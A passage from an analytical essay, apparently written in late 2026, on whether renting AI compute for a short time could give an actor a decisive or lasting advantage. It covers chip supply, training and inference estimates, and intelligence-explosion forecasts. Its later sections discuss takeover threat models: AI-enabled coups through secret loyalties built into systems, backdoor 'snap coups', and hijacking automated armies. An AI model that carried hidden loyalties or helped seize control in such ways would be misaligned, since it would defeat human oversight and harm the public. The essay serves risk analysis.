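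Dividing the total by 20 million gives a ratio of 0.01 to 0.1 for a newcomer. OpenAI would have needed only about 6.5 million more from outside the group, so its ratio is 0.03 to 0.3.

| Target | Rentable ratio |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin, February 2020 | 0.005 |
| Ethereum, February 2020 | 0.02 |
| **The five leading AI developers, for a newcomer, late 2026** | **0.01–0.1** |
| **The other four developers, for OpenAI, late 2026** | **0.03–0.3** |
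| Ethereum Classic, July 2020 | About 1 |
| Expanse, February 2020 | 70 |

For a newcomer, the AI market looks much more like Ethereum, where nobody is known to have used rented computing power to double-spend, than like Ethereum Classic. The available capacity would have to grow tenfold to a hundredfold for the ratio to reach 1, even if the leading developers' fleets didn't grow at all. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction without changing that conclusion. OpenAI is in a stronger position, but it would still have needed more than three times the high estimate.

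Waiting would make the newcomer's position worse. In early 2027, it could add the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering, the 20,000 GB300s available from February, and over 600 MW that Nvidia and several smaller clouds are preparing, mostly for leases of one to three years. Together, these might provide 0.8 million H100e, but the five developers' fleets would grow by more than 6 million H100e in three months at the projected rate of 10% a month.

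### Scattered and interruptible chips

Many of the chips in the high estimate are in small clusters or offered on spot terms, which makes them much less useful for training a large model than for running one. The estimate assumes that all chips are equally useful.

In a typical large training run, each group of chips works on a different batch of data. All the groups then combine their results and update the model before starting the next step. A slow connection between two sites can therefore delay the entire run. Losing a machine can also delay it, because the others have to wait while the operator replaces the machine and reloads the last saved copy of the model.

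If a renter trains on 100,000 spot chips in servers of eight, and providers take back 1% of the servers each day, the run is interrupted 125 times a day, or about once every 12 minutes. Spare servers and frequent saving reduce the delay, but the run still wastes a lot of time. If the same chips were answering users' requests, the renter would lose only 1% of its capacity each day, plus the requests in progress on the lost servers.

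Inference still needs some fast connections, because a large model may be spread over dozens of chips. SemiAnalysis notes that many such models run best on racks of 72 linked GB300s. But the racks handle separate requests, so one can be in Texas and another in Norway.

Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 fits this pattern. SpaceX had found the site hard to combine with its other data centres, and Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve its subscribers.

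A developer with its own large cluster can use scattered chips more effectively than a newcomer without one, because it can move its inference to rented machines and use the cluster for training. In December, Musk said that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s so that it could use all the capacity it had kept in Colossus 2 for training. He would consider only chips that were already running, from suppliers with good software support and physical security. An incumbent that rents a few hundred thousand scattered chips can therefore free nearly as much well-connected capacity for training.

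### What could make more compute available

A fall in demand would free the most chips. There were some signs of one in late 2026, but the price evidence is mixed. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents and the price of AI output moved in opposite directions during the year. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's prices per token (a short piece of text) fell 49%. Lower token prices might mean that customers were losing interest, or that cheaper AI was attracting more use and keeping the chips busy. In June, Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. SemiAnalysis attributed November's lower rents to new supply, not weaker demand.

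The slump would have to be severe for a newcomer to rent 20 million H100e. At least 70% of the chips outside the five developers' fleets would have to be idle, and on the lower estimate of running chips, there would not be enough even if all of them were. For OpenAI to rent its 6.5 million, between 23% and 41% would have to be idle. That is conceivable in a crash, but OpenAI would need a reason and the money to expand while everyone else was cutting back.

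Older chips are a less promising source of rented compute than the expected growth in shipments suggests. Parekh cites a JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, so many owners will replace their current chips. But the five leading developers probably now use more compute than the whole world had running at the end of 2025. Demand for old chips also held up well during the shortage. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases until 2028.

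Compute futures would affect the cost of renting more than the supply of chips. A cash-settled future pays its holder when an index of rental prices rises, but it doesn't provide any machines. A renter who bought enough futures before starting to rent could recover part of the price increase it caused from the sellers of those futures, much as someone attacking a cryptocurrency can profit by betting against it. The futures market would have to be very large, and an exchange could limit the size of the renter's position. Futures might also indirectly increase the supply of chips for short rentals. Providers now sign five-year contracts partly to protect themselves from falling prices, and a provider that could get the same protection from futures might keep more chips available for short rentals.

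A provider in financial trouble could release a lot of capacity at once. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that investors wanted a return of 15% to 16% on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds in November, although most of its debt carried 7% interest. If a company like CoreWeave failed, its creditors might welcome a customer who could pay in advance for thousands of idle chips. But many of the chips would still be under contract to existing customers, who would try to keep them, and hyperscalers back some of the largest contracts. The neoclouds are also too small to supply a newcomer's majority. If owners other than the five hyperscalers kept their 29% share of the world's AI compute during 2026 and the forecast growth held, they had 10 to 14 million H100e running at the end of the year. A newcomer that rented all of it would still have fallen well short of 20 million.

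## Converting rented compute into AI capability

A newcomer might have been able to rent a million H100e for 30 days in late 2026. That is enough to train a model with about twice the compute of the largest training run on public record, or to run millions of copies of an existing model. But either job requires more than chips, so the same million H100e could yield anything from a frontier model to very little, depending on the renter.

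### Hashes and accumulated capability

A hash counts as soon as a miner computes it. A thief who rented a machine an hour ago gets as many hashes per second from it as a miner who has owned the same model for years, and needs no research record, private data or specialist staff.

The value of an hour on an AI chip depends on what the user already has: the weights of earlier models, training methods, data, and people who know how to run large jobs. Two models in Epoch AI's data show how much this can matter. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, though that estimate is speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2.

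The difference in scores is well within the margin of error, but Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the same index to estimate a slope equivalent to about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, 86 times the compute should have added about 29 points, roughly the gap between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model trained with less compute apparently made up the whole difference through better methods and data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had.

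### Training a new model

The compute in a training run is a simple product:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. For a million H100s at 40% utilisation over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, this gives:

1,000,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 per second) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 operations

The peak speed here is for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers have long used for training. The H100e unit is based on the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so a renter able to train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation could reach about 2 × 10^27.

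However, 40% is generous for a cluster this large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, the same lease provides 3.8 to 9.0 × 10^26 operations. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results, they assume only 5% to 20%, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts.

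A training run of 10^27 operations would be about twice the size of Grok 4's, which was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary. But that record is old, and developers now publish too little for good estimates of their newest models. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, they reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. Some outsiders guess that the biggest models of early 2026 used around 10^27. By these estimates, the rented month would buy a run roughly as large as the biggest of early 2026 and perhaps a fifth the size of the latest ones.

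A newcomer would also have to fit in much more than the final run. Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models, including post-training:

| Developer | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
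| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If a newcomer divided its month of compute in the same proportions, its final run would get only 1.0 to 2.3 × 10^26 operations. That is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) but less than half of Grok 4's.

The experiments also have to come first. Transformer cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who says that a developer needs to be sure of its algorithms before committing to a long and expensive run. A careful renter would do these experiments beforehand on a small cluster. If it then spends five days getting the software to work on the rented machines, loses three to failed jobs, and keeps the last five for post-training, it has 17 days left for pre-training. At 40% utilisation, those days provide about 5.8 × 10^26 operations,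 slightly more than Grok 4's total. At 20%, they provide half as much.

A follower can skip some experiments by reading the leaders' papers, training on their models' answers, or concentrating on an approach it knows has worked for someone else. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai was also behind the frontier and its share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

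The best argument for a short burst of rented compute is that chips can partly replace time. A million chips for 30 days provide as many chip-hours as 333,000 chips for 90 days, so a developer with a training recipe ready could finish two months earlier. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and expects developers could use more chips instead if runs stop getting longer. But extra chips only let each update of the model use more data, and beyond some point more data barely improves the update.

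### Using the chips for research

A developer could instead use the burst to find better methods. Whether that works depends on what holds research back: too few experiments, too few researchers to design and interpret them, or the time each round of experiments takes.

Economists describe the relationship between the first two with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

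Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute over this period, and Whitfill and Wu measured how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee. They got opposite answers from two models:

- In the baseline model, any unit of research compute is as useful as any other. The companies shifted heavily towards compute as it became cheaper, and σ comes out at 2.58.
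- In the "frontier experiments" model, a useful experiment has to be close in size to the latest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models were growing so quickly. Here, σ is about zero.

Whitfill and Wu asked whether unlimited AI researchers could make progress with a fixed amount of compute. Their formula also applies to the opposite case, in which a renter's compute jumps while its staff stays the same. The table assumes that compute and staff have equal weight and were in balance before the rental.

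| Version of the model | σ | Research effort after a tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.58 | 4.6 times as much |
| Baseline, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 2.9 times as much |
| Frontier experiments | About 0 | No increase |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe its result as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is on the other side of the line between substitutes and complements.

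The estimate of zero is also weaker than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make that estimate badly wrong. Both results rest on only 27 observations. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

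The weights given to labour and compute also matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in research generally, based on labour's share of American R&D spending. At that weight, with σ = 1, a tenfold increase in all other inputs would only double research effort. AI research seems to rely more on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's weight is one third, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies research effort by 4.6.

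The time research takes is a separate obstacle, especially for somebody with a 30-day lease. Whitfill and Wu's equation allows for a penalty when many people or machines work in parallel, since they duplicate work and can't use results that nobody has obtained yet. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, ten times the effort gives about three times the progress, so a month of work achieves what would normally take about three months, not ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises the possibility that, for technology in general, there is a fixed lag of a few years before extra research effort produces progress. The lag in AI research may be much shorter, but even a two-month lag would outlast the lease.

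### Replacing the missing researchers with AI

The renter could run AI researchers on some of its chips, so the rented compute would supply research labour as well as experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the labour and leaves aside shortages of compute for experiments. In the model, better technology lets each unit of compute do more research work and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks are complements, so more AI work on some can't make up for missing human work on the rest. Renting more chips adds AI work, but only better technology reduces the human-only share.

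Cunningham and colleagues use a three-step calculation to estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without any growth in compute or human staff.

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. They therefore take the return to research effort as 1.
2. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, if capability is the exponential of the ECI score.
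3. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of these two numbers and the effect of capability on research effort is more than 1. One more ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% per point. This assumes that AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive while Anthropic's models gained 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure comes from a survey of those engineers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. But 9% is an average from February 2025 onwards, and they expect the effect to be rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

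AI is also taking on more of the work of AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they still failed most complex debugging tasks. This is a serious weakness for a newcomer, who would have to get a million unfamiliar chips working in a few weeks.

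### Running copies of an existing model

Inference is the quickest use of a burst because the renter can skip training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides enough detail to estimate how many copies of a model a million H100e could run, using the example of Kimi K2.6 on racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

1. A rack holds 72 chips, each worth about 2.53 H100e, so a million H100e fill about 5,500 racks.
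2. Each rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second when the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each request. All the racks together produce about 2.2 billion.
3. A user needs roughly 35 tokens a second for the model to feel acceptably fast. Dividing 2.2 billion by 35 gives about 63 million copies working at once.

Longer requests take much more memory and computing time. Epoch AI treats 25,000 tokens as a typical request length for AI agents that write software, and some of these agents' sessions run to several hundred thousand tokens.

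A stronger model would also need more compute to run. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price as profit while Moonshot charges close to cost. This implies that GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much compute per token.

| Tokens the model reads per request | Copies of Kimi K2.6 | Copies of a model like GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
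| 8,000 | 63 million | 17 million |
| 25,000 | 19 million | 5 million |
| 128,000 | 1.6 million | 0.4 million |

These figures are for recent, tightly connected racks, and a million actual H100s would run fewer copies. The estimate also leaves out agents' frequent reuse of text they have already processed, which would raise the number of copies.

Even 5 million copies of a model are not equivalent to 5 million skilled employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

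Extra copies help most when one success is enough and checking an answer is easy, as in looking for a flaw in software. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a thousand attempts find the flaw about 63% of the time and five thousand find it over 99% of the time. If the model can't solve the problem, more attempts don't help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than in this calculation.

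### How far open weights trail the frontier

A renter needs a model's weights to run copies of it on rented chips. Frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models over the internet. Buying that access isn't a substitute, because the developer can see unusual use and cut the customer off. So most renters would have to use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

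In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

The lag seems longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months. These comparisons cover public models, so a developer with a stronger unreleased model has a larger lead than they show.

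A model several months behind the best ones can still do serious work. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A renter with many chips could develop such attacks against many programs at once.

A renter could use the burst to improve an open model instead of training one from scratch. At 10% utilisation, a million H100s provide about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, 44 times the compute that went into Kimi K2.5. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how much this would help. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers have published little about how reinforcement learning improves with scale, and that researchers are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks for models to practise on.

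### Three renters with the same chips

Suppose a frontier developer, a company experienced in running open-weight models, and a state with little AI experience each rent a million H100e for 30 days.

| | Frontier developer | Company using open weights | State with little AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the first day | Its own best model | An open model 4 to 7 months behind | The same open model |
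| New model by the last day | One of up to about 10^27 operations, if the recipe was ready | An improved version of the open model | Probably none worth using |
| Gain in research | Many more experiments for an experienced team | Some, mainly in adapting models | Little |
| Copies for typical agent work | About 5 million | About 19 million, of a weaker model | Up to 19 million, once its staff can run them |

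The frontier developer gets the most from each chip but the smallest proportional increase. OpenAI probably had about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, so another million would add only 14%. It could also immediately use the chips for work it already does, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

The company using open weights could go from thousands of chips to a million and run its model on a scale that only the largest developers normally reach. Its model wouldn't be the best, so the company would benefit mainly on tasks where many attempts can make up for a weaker model.

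The state has money and legal powers but nobody who has managed a cluster of this size. It could hire a cloud provider to run an open model, which would bring it close to the company's position within weeks. A state that could order a domestic developer to hand over its model weights and lend its engineers would belong in the first column, even if its own officials had little AI experience.

### What to check first

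An analyst should start by identifying the strongest weights the renter can load on machines it controls. This is usually the easiest input to establish, and it determines what the renter can do in the first week. If the weights belong to an open-weight model, the analyst can test that model directly on the task of concern.

The analyst should next check the largest job the renter's team has run and the utilisation it achieved. A team whose biggest cluster had a thousand chips would probably spend much of the month learning to operate a million. For a training run, the analyst should also look for a tested recipe, a prepared dataset and signs of earlier experiments on a smaller cluster. Without these, the renter will have to use lease time to prepare, and any new model is likely to be much smaller than that many chips could otherwise train.

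Staff matter most if the renter wants to do research. Meta's laboratory had about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, as many as the renters in this example, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. Meta had offered top researchers enormous pay packages, which suggests that it didn't expect chips alone to be enough.

xAI is the best historical evidence for the opposite view. About two years after the company started, it released Grok 4, whose ECI score matched those of the best OpenAI and Google models at the time. A very large cluster helped xAI catch up quickly. But it had also recruited experienced researchers and had its chips for much longer than a month, so its success doesn't show that compute alone is enough.

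A clearer case would be a team without frontier experience that rented a large cluster and trained a leading model within a few months, without hiring experts or copying another leading model's answers. Studies inside the laboratories could also help settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. If doubling compute alone sped up progress nearly as much as doubling both, a lack of staff would be a much smaller obstacle for a renter.

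AI could also remove the need for experienced staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. The first such system would probably belong to a frontier developer and help only that developer. An outsider would benefit once it could download an open-weight model able to plan, debug and finish a large training run without expert help.

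## Judging whether a short lead could have lasting effects

An actor that rented a million chips for a month might come away with a better model, a secret discovery, stolen money or even a public office. A decisive advantage is much less likely, because rivals would have to remain unable to catch up after the chips were returned. A lead of a few weeks could keep them from catching up only if AI progress were many times faster than it was in late 2026. Well-informed forecasters disagree about whether progress will become that fast soon.

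### Nothing special happens at 51%

On a blockchain, the software gives control to whoever holds a majority, but AI has no such rule. An actor with 60% of the compute in use can run one and a half times as many experiments as everyone else combined, but nobody has to obey it, and going from 49% to 51% of the compute changes almost nothing.

A share much smaller than a majority can be enough for some purposes. For example, a renter searching for a software flaw only has to find it before somebody fixes it, however much compute its rivals have.

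Gains from a burst of AI are also harder to keep because no rule makes others preserve them. After a double-spend, honest miners preserve the thief's version of the ledger. Someone who gains from a burst of AI needs another way to preserve the gain, such as information that stays secret or an army that obeys whoever holds office. Without one, the advantage probably ends when the rental does.

### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

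The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an AI project has this advantage if its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world. It could then form a "singleton", a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the winner could make its lead permanent by forcibly stopping all other AI programmes.

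Bostrom's argument depends on how much capability changes during the leader's head start. In past technology races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. That lead means a small gap in capability if progress is slow, but if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts only slightly behind may be far inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence (AI much more capable than people in nearly every field).

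Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies in Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A small group also does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which is conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that the team wouldn't need most of the world's output if it could overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the major armies. Christiano answered that a firm that grew dominant through AI was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. A renter is especially exposed because somebody else already owns its most important assets.

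Historical examples support both sides. Readers of Grace's post pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, though disease and many local allies helped them. They also argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. One reader doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The American monopoly lasted four years and didn't lead to world domination, but the United States never tried to use it that way, so this is only weak evidence that such a lead can't be decisive.

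In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues from historical cases that a leader could win even without a sudden jump in capability. The opposing view is that close followers and coalitions would hold the leader back. Kokotajlo presents the historical analogy as at best one argument among many.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* discusses whether a military coup that held power for a few days would count as a decisive advantage. It would not, because a decisive advantage requires lasting control, but the coup could still kill many people or destroy a constitution.

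### How AI could help a small group seize a state

Control of one country requires less than control of the world, so a short lead might matter more there. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI that could do these people's work would remove that check. A small group might control such AI in three ways:

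- Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on.
- A group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Rented compute mainly helps an actor gain exclusive access to AI, and only partly. Davidson and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which one person has millions of superintelligent systems. A million H100e could run about 5 million copies of a model like GPT-5.5, so a renter could already match that number, though not with superintelligent systems. A renter using an open-weight model also lacks exclusive access to it, since anyone can download it.

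Governments would take years to put AI in charge of much of an army or civil service. Once they had, a takeover could be very quick. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns of "snap coups", in which someone seizes control of a powerful AI system through a backdoor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on an automated army could both disarm its owner and give the attacker command of the army. The length of a renter's lease would then matter less than how secure these systems were.

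Some coups are quick even without automated armies. In episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Davidson explains that a military coup works because people go along with it when they believe it will succeed. This is the closest political parallel to a reorg. An executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power, usually takes many steps and much longer than a 30-day lease.

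*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who argues that a short lead would have that result must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* questions whether even a state that won an AI race could remain stable, since whoever controlled its AI could overthrow its government.

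### The argument in five premises

The argument that a rented lead could become a decisive advantage needs all of these premises:

1. The rental gives the actor a real lead in a task that matters.
2. The actor finishes the task before the lead ends.
3. Nobody stops the actor in the meantime.
4. After the chips go back, the actor still has something that gives it control over its rivals.
5. The rivals can neither match that thing nor undo its effects.

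If all five premises are true, the actor has gained a decisive advantage. The table gives a rough judgement of each premise for leads of different lengths.

| Premise | Days | Weeks | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real lead | Possible by running many copies of an existing model | Possible by improving that model too | Possible by training a new model |
| Task finished in time | Plausible for a theft or a move in a crisis | Plausible for a search whose answers are easy to check | Plausible for a round of research |
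| Nobody intervenes | Plausible | Doubtful for a very large rental | Unlikely for a very large rental |
| Control over rivals remains | Unlikely, except within one institution or country | Unlikely | Possible if research is accelerating sharply |
| Rivals can't match or undo it | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, unless the leader improves faster than they can recover |

A longer lease lets the renter do more but also gives rivals more time to notice and respond. The five premises aren't independent, because very fast AI progress would make the lead larger, the task quicker and recovery harder. Multiplying their separate probabilities could therefore give far too low an answer. If each premise had a 50% chance of being true, for example, that method would give only about a 3% chance that all five are true.

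### What stays after the chips go back

Copies of a model stop running when the lease ends, unless the renter can move them to other machines. A company that ran 19 million copies of an open model on a million H100e could run only about 190,000 on 10,000 H100e. Any plan that needs millions of AI workers indefinitely, such as replacing a hostile civil service, therefore needs permanent access to compute.

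An actor would keep its trained weights after the rental ended, but they would lose value as other models improved. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model trained with twice as much compute as any rival would lose that lead in about five months. Open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, so even people outside the leading labs would soon have something similar.

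The advantage from a discovery lasts longer if nobody else makes it and nobody can repair the weakness it exploits. The actor keeps any money it gains until somebody recovers or freezes it. Stolen information is worse for the victim, who can't make the thief forget it. A seized position, such as control of a company or a ministry, lasts as long as enough people accept it.

### A research lead that feeds itself

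The most likely route to a decisive advantage is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil describes a version that needs no additional chips. In his scenario, better AI systems use a fixed pool of compute more efficiently, which might produce ten years of progress in six months.

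A brief rental could create a lasting lead if it started this process early, because each improvement would help produce the next. With exponential growth, an actor that stays one month ahead keeps the same proportional advantage. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that with faster-than-exponential growth, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path.

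A simple curve shows the size of the effect. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the leader's curve would shoot up to infinity. If the follower is τ behind, the ratio of their capabilities is

leader ÷ follower = 1 + τ/(*T* − *t*)

With a one-month lead, the leader is only 4% more capable two years before *T*, but twice as capable one month before and about five times as capable one week before. Capability cannot become infinite, so the curve must flatten at some point, and if it flattens early, the large gap never appears.

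A lead's value also depends on how much progress it represents. *The free world must prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can decide a war. Iraq lost badly despite having the world's fourth-largest army. The table converts a lead in calendar time into the number of years the same progress would have taken at an earlier, slower rate.

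| Lead in calendar time | Progress at 2 times the earlier rate | Progress at 20 times the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 weeks | About 5 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 20 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 20 years |

The twofold rate is close to a measurement at Anthropic in late 2026, while the twentyfold rate comes from Erdil's hypothetical of ten years of progress in six months. Even at the twentyfold rate, a one-month lead would amount to 20 months of progress, far short of Aschenbrenner's 20 years, which would take a 240-fold acceleration. A lead in AI research also isn't yet a lead in weapons, because somebody still has to build and test them.

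The rental may also give a shorter lead than its size suggests. Another million H100e would increase OpenAI's projected fleet by 14%, but that fleet is growing about fourfold a year, so OpenAI would reach the same size about five weeks later without renting. In those five weeks, it could make ten weeks of progress at the twofold rate, or almost two years of progress at the twentyfold rate. A newcomer could gain more in proportion, but it would lose most of its compute when the rental ended, just when it wanted to continue the process. Rivals with large permanent fleets could then overtake it.

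This route would probably take months, even for a developer with a strong model and an experienced team. Limits on turning compute into research could stop it, as could a failure to secure the results. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligent model in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The victim would lose its lead at once. Renting data centres increases the risk of theft because the renter has to trust the owner's staff and physical security. Even without stealing the weights, rivals could study the leader's products, hire its researchers or repeat its experiments.

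A short lead could also have lasting effects through a slower, commercial process. *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a competition in which feedback makes an initial lead grow, making it increasingly hard for followers to catch up. Rented compute could help start this process by letting a developer serve more customers, whose payments finance more compute. Anthropic used Colossus 1 to raise its usage limits, and some of the customers this attracted might stay. But they could also leave for a better or cheaper product, so a lasting advantage would probably require many months of continued success.

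### Forecasts of acceleration

The strongest evidence of acceleration so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI. Progress on less clearly defined parts of research may have accelerated less.

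Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this kind of evidence:

- On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.
- On 16 November, Patel published an interview in which Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking privately, gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This assumes that nobody slows development down.
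- On 27 November, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%. Erdil put it at 10% to 20%, with a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Patel argues that mathematics is a preview of AI research. AI systems have become extremely good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and a method that makes training more efficient is valuable even if nobody understands why it works. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still accepts that gaps in basic learning ability make current models less productive.

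Erdil doubts that the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude before running out. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, recounts that the technologist Ramez Naam argued in September that an explosion was not imminent. Smith doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on an explosion. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that many people shortened their forecasts after METR's report.

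These percentages are estimates of the chance that anyone's AI will improve that fast, not the chance that a renter gains a decisive advantage. The rental would also have to come at the right moment and put one actor far enough ahead of others whose AI was improving too. Erdil's lower estimate is still high enough that a regulator should prepare for the possibility, especially among developers that already have large fleets.

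### A single discovery

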